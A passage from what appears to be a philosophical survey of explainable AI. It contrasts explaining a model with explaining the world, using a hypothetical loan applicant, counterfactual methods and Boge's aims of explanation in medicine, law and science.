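| Why does the program approve people who meet two conditions? | The function (F) | The model and its training (M and O) |
| Why do some borrowers fail to repay? | The world (S) | The function (F), with other evidence about borrowers |

This helps with some of the earlier disagreements. Páez complains that Erasmus and colleagues cannot explain a whole model, because the four accounts they use explain only particular events. That objection concerns the second row, but their explanation of a single mammogram belongs in the first. Räz points out that someone who only wants to know about an output may still benefit from an explanation that uses the model's inner workings. Ana, for example, has no interest in the lender's code for its own sake, but she might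 learn from it that her address affected the result.

Räz is a pluralist about both interpretability and explanation, and warns that the kinds of one do not correspond neatly to the kinds of the other. He also rejects the claim that all explanations are contrastive. If a model is simple enough, such as a linear formula with a few variables, we can answer the open question of why someone got a certain prediction without first choosing an alternative to compare it with. The lending rule is another example, since we can use it with Ana's file to work out what any other answers on her application would have led to.

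The distinction between the model and the world also affects Páez's criticism of counterfactual methods. He objects that they usually change one input and hold the others fixed, although in life the inputs may affect each other. For instance, Ana might raise her income by taking a job in another city, but borrow money to move there, and the lender would then refuse her again because of her debt. This is a serious problem if we want to advise her on what to do, but not if we only want to explain the program, because we can set its inputs to any values we like.

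The direction of explanation can also differ. If a program estimates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of a shadow explains the program's estimate but not the height of the pole.

Boge distinguishes the immediate aim of explaining some part of a model from the ultimate aim, which depends on where people use the model. In medicine, the ultimate aim may be to save lives with treatments that patients accept. He cites a conference where people had to choose between a human surgeon, with a 15 per cent risk of death, and a robot that nobody could explain, with a 2 per cent risk. All but one chose the human. Explaining the robot might persuade some of them to accept the safer operation, but the ultimate aim would be to keep them alive. In law, the ultimate aim may be to find out who is responsible for a decision.

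In science, Boge thinks the ultimate aim is to understand phenomena such as how proteins fold, and explaining the model is at most a step towards this. He describes three ways in which machine learning could help:

- Researchers explain how a successful model makes its predictions, and learn from it a new way to study the phenomenon.
- They use XAI to find out which variables the model relies on, and build a separate theory or formula that makes the same predictions and that people can understand.
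- They use machine learning to learn about the phenomenon directly, without explaining the model.

Physicists have begun to try the second approach. Boge cites work by Wetzel that turns what a network has learned into a formula people can read. He warns that researchers have so far done this with data they already understood well, and that it may be much harder with new data.

Even with a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, a scientist would still have to test whether the model is right about the world. If two rules fit the lender's past loans equally well, an economist will not learn which one is right about borrowers by examining the programs that apply them.
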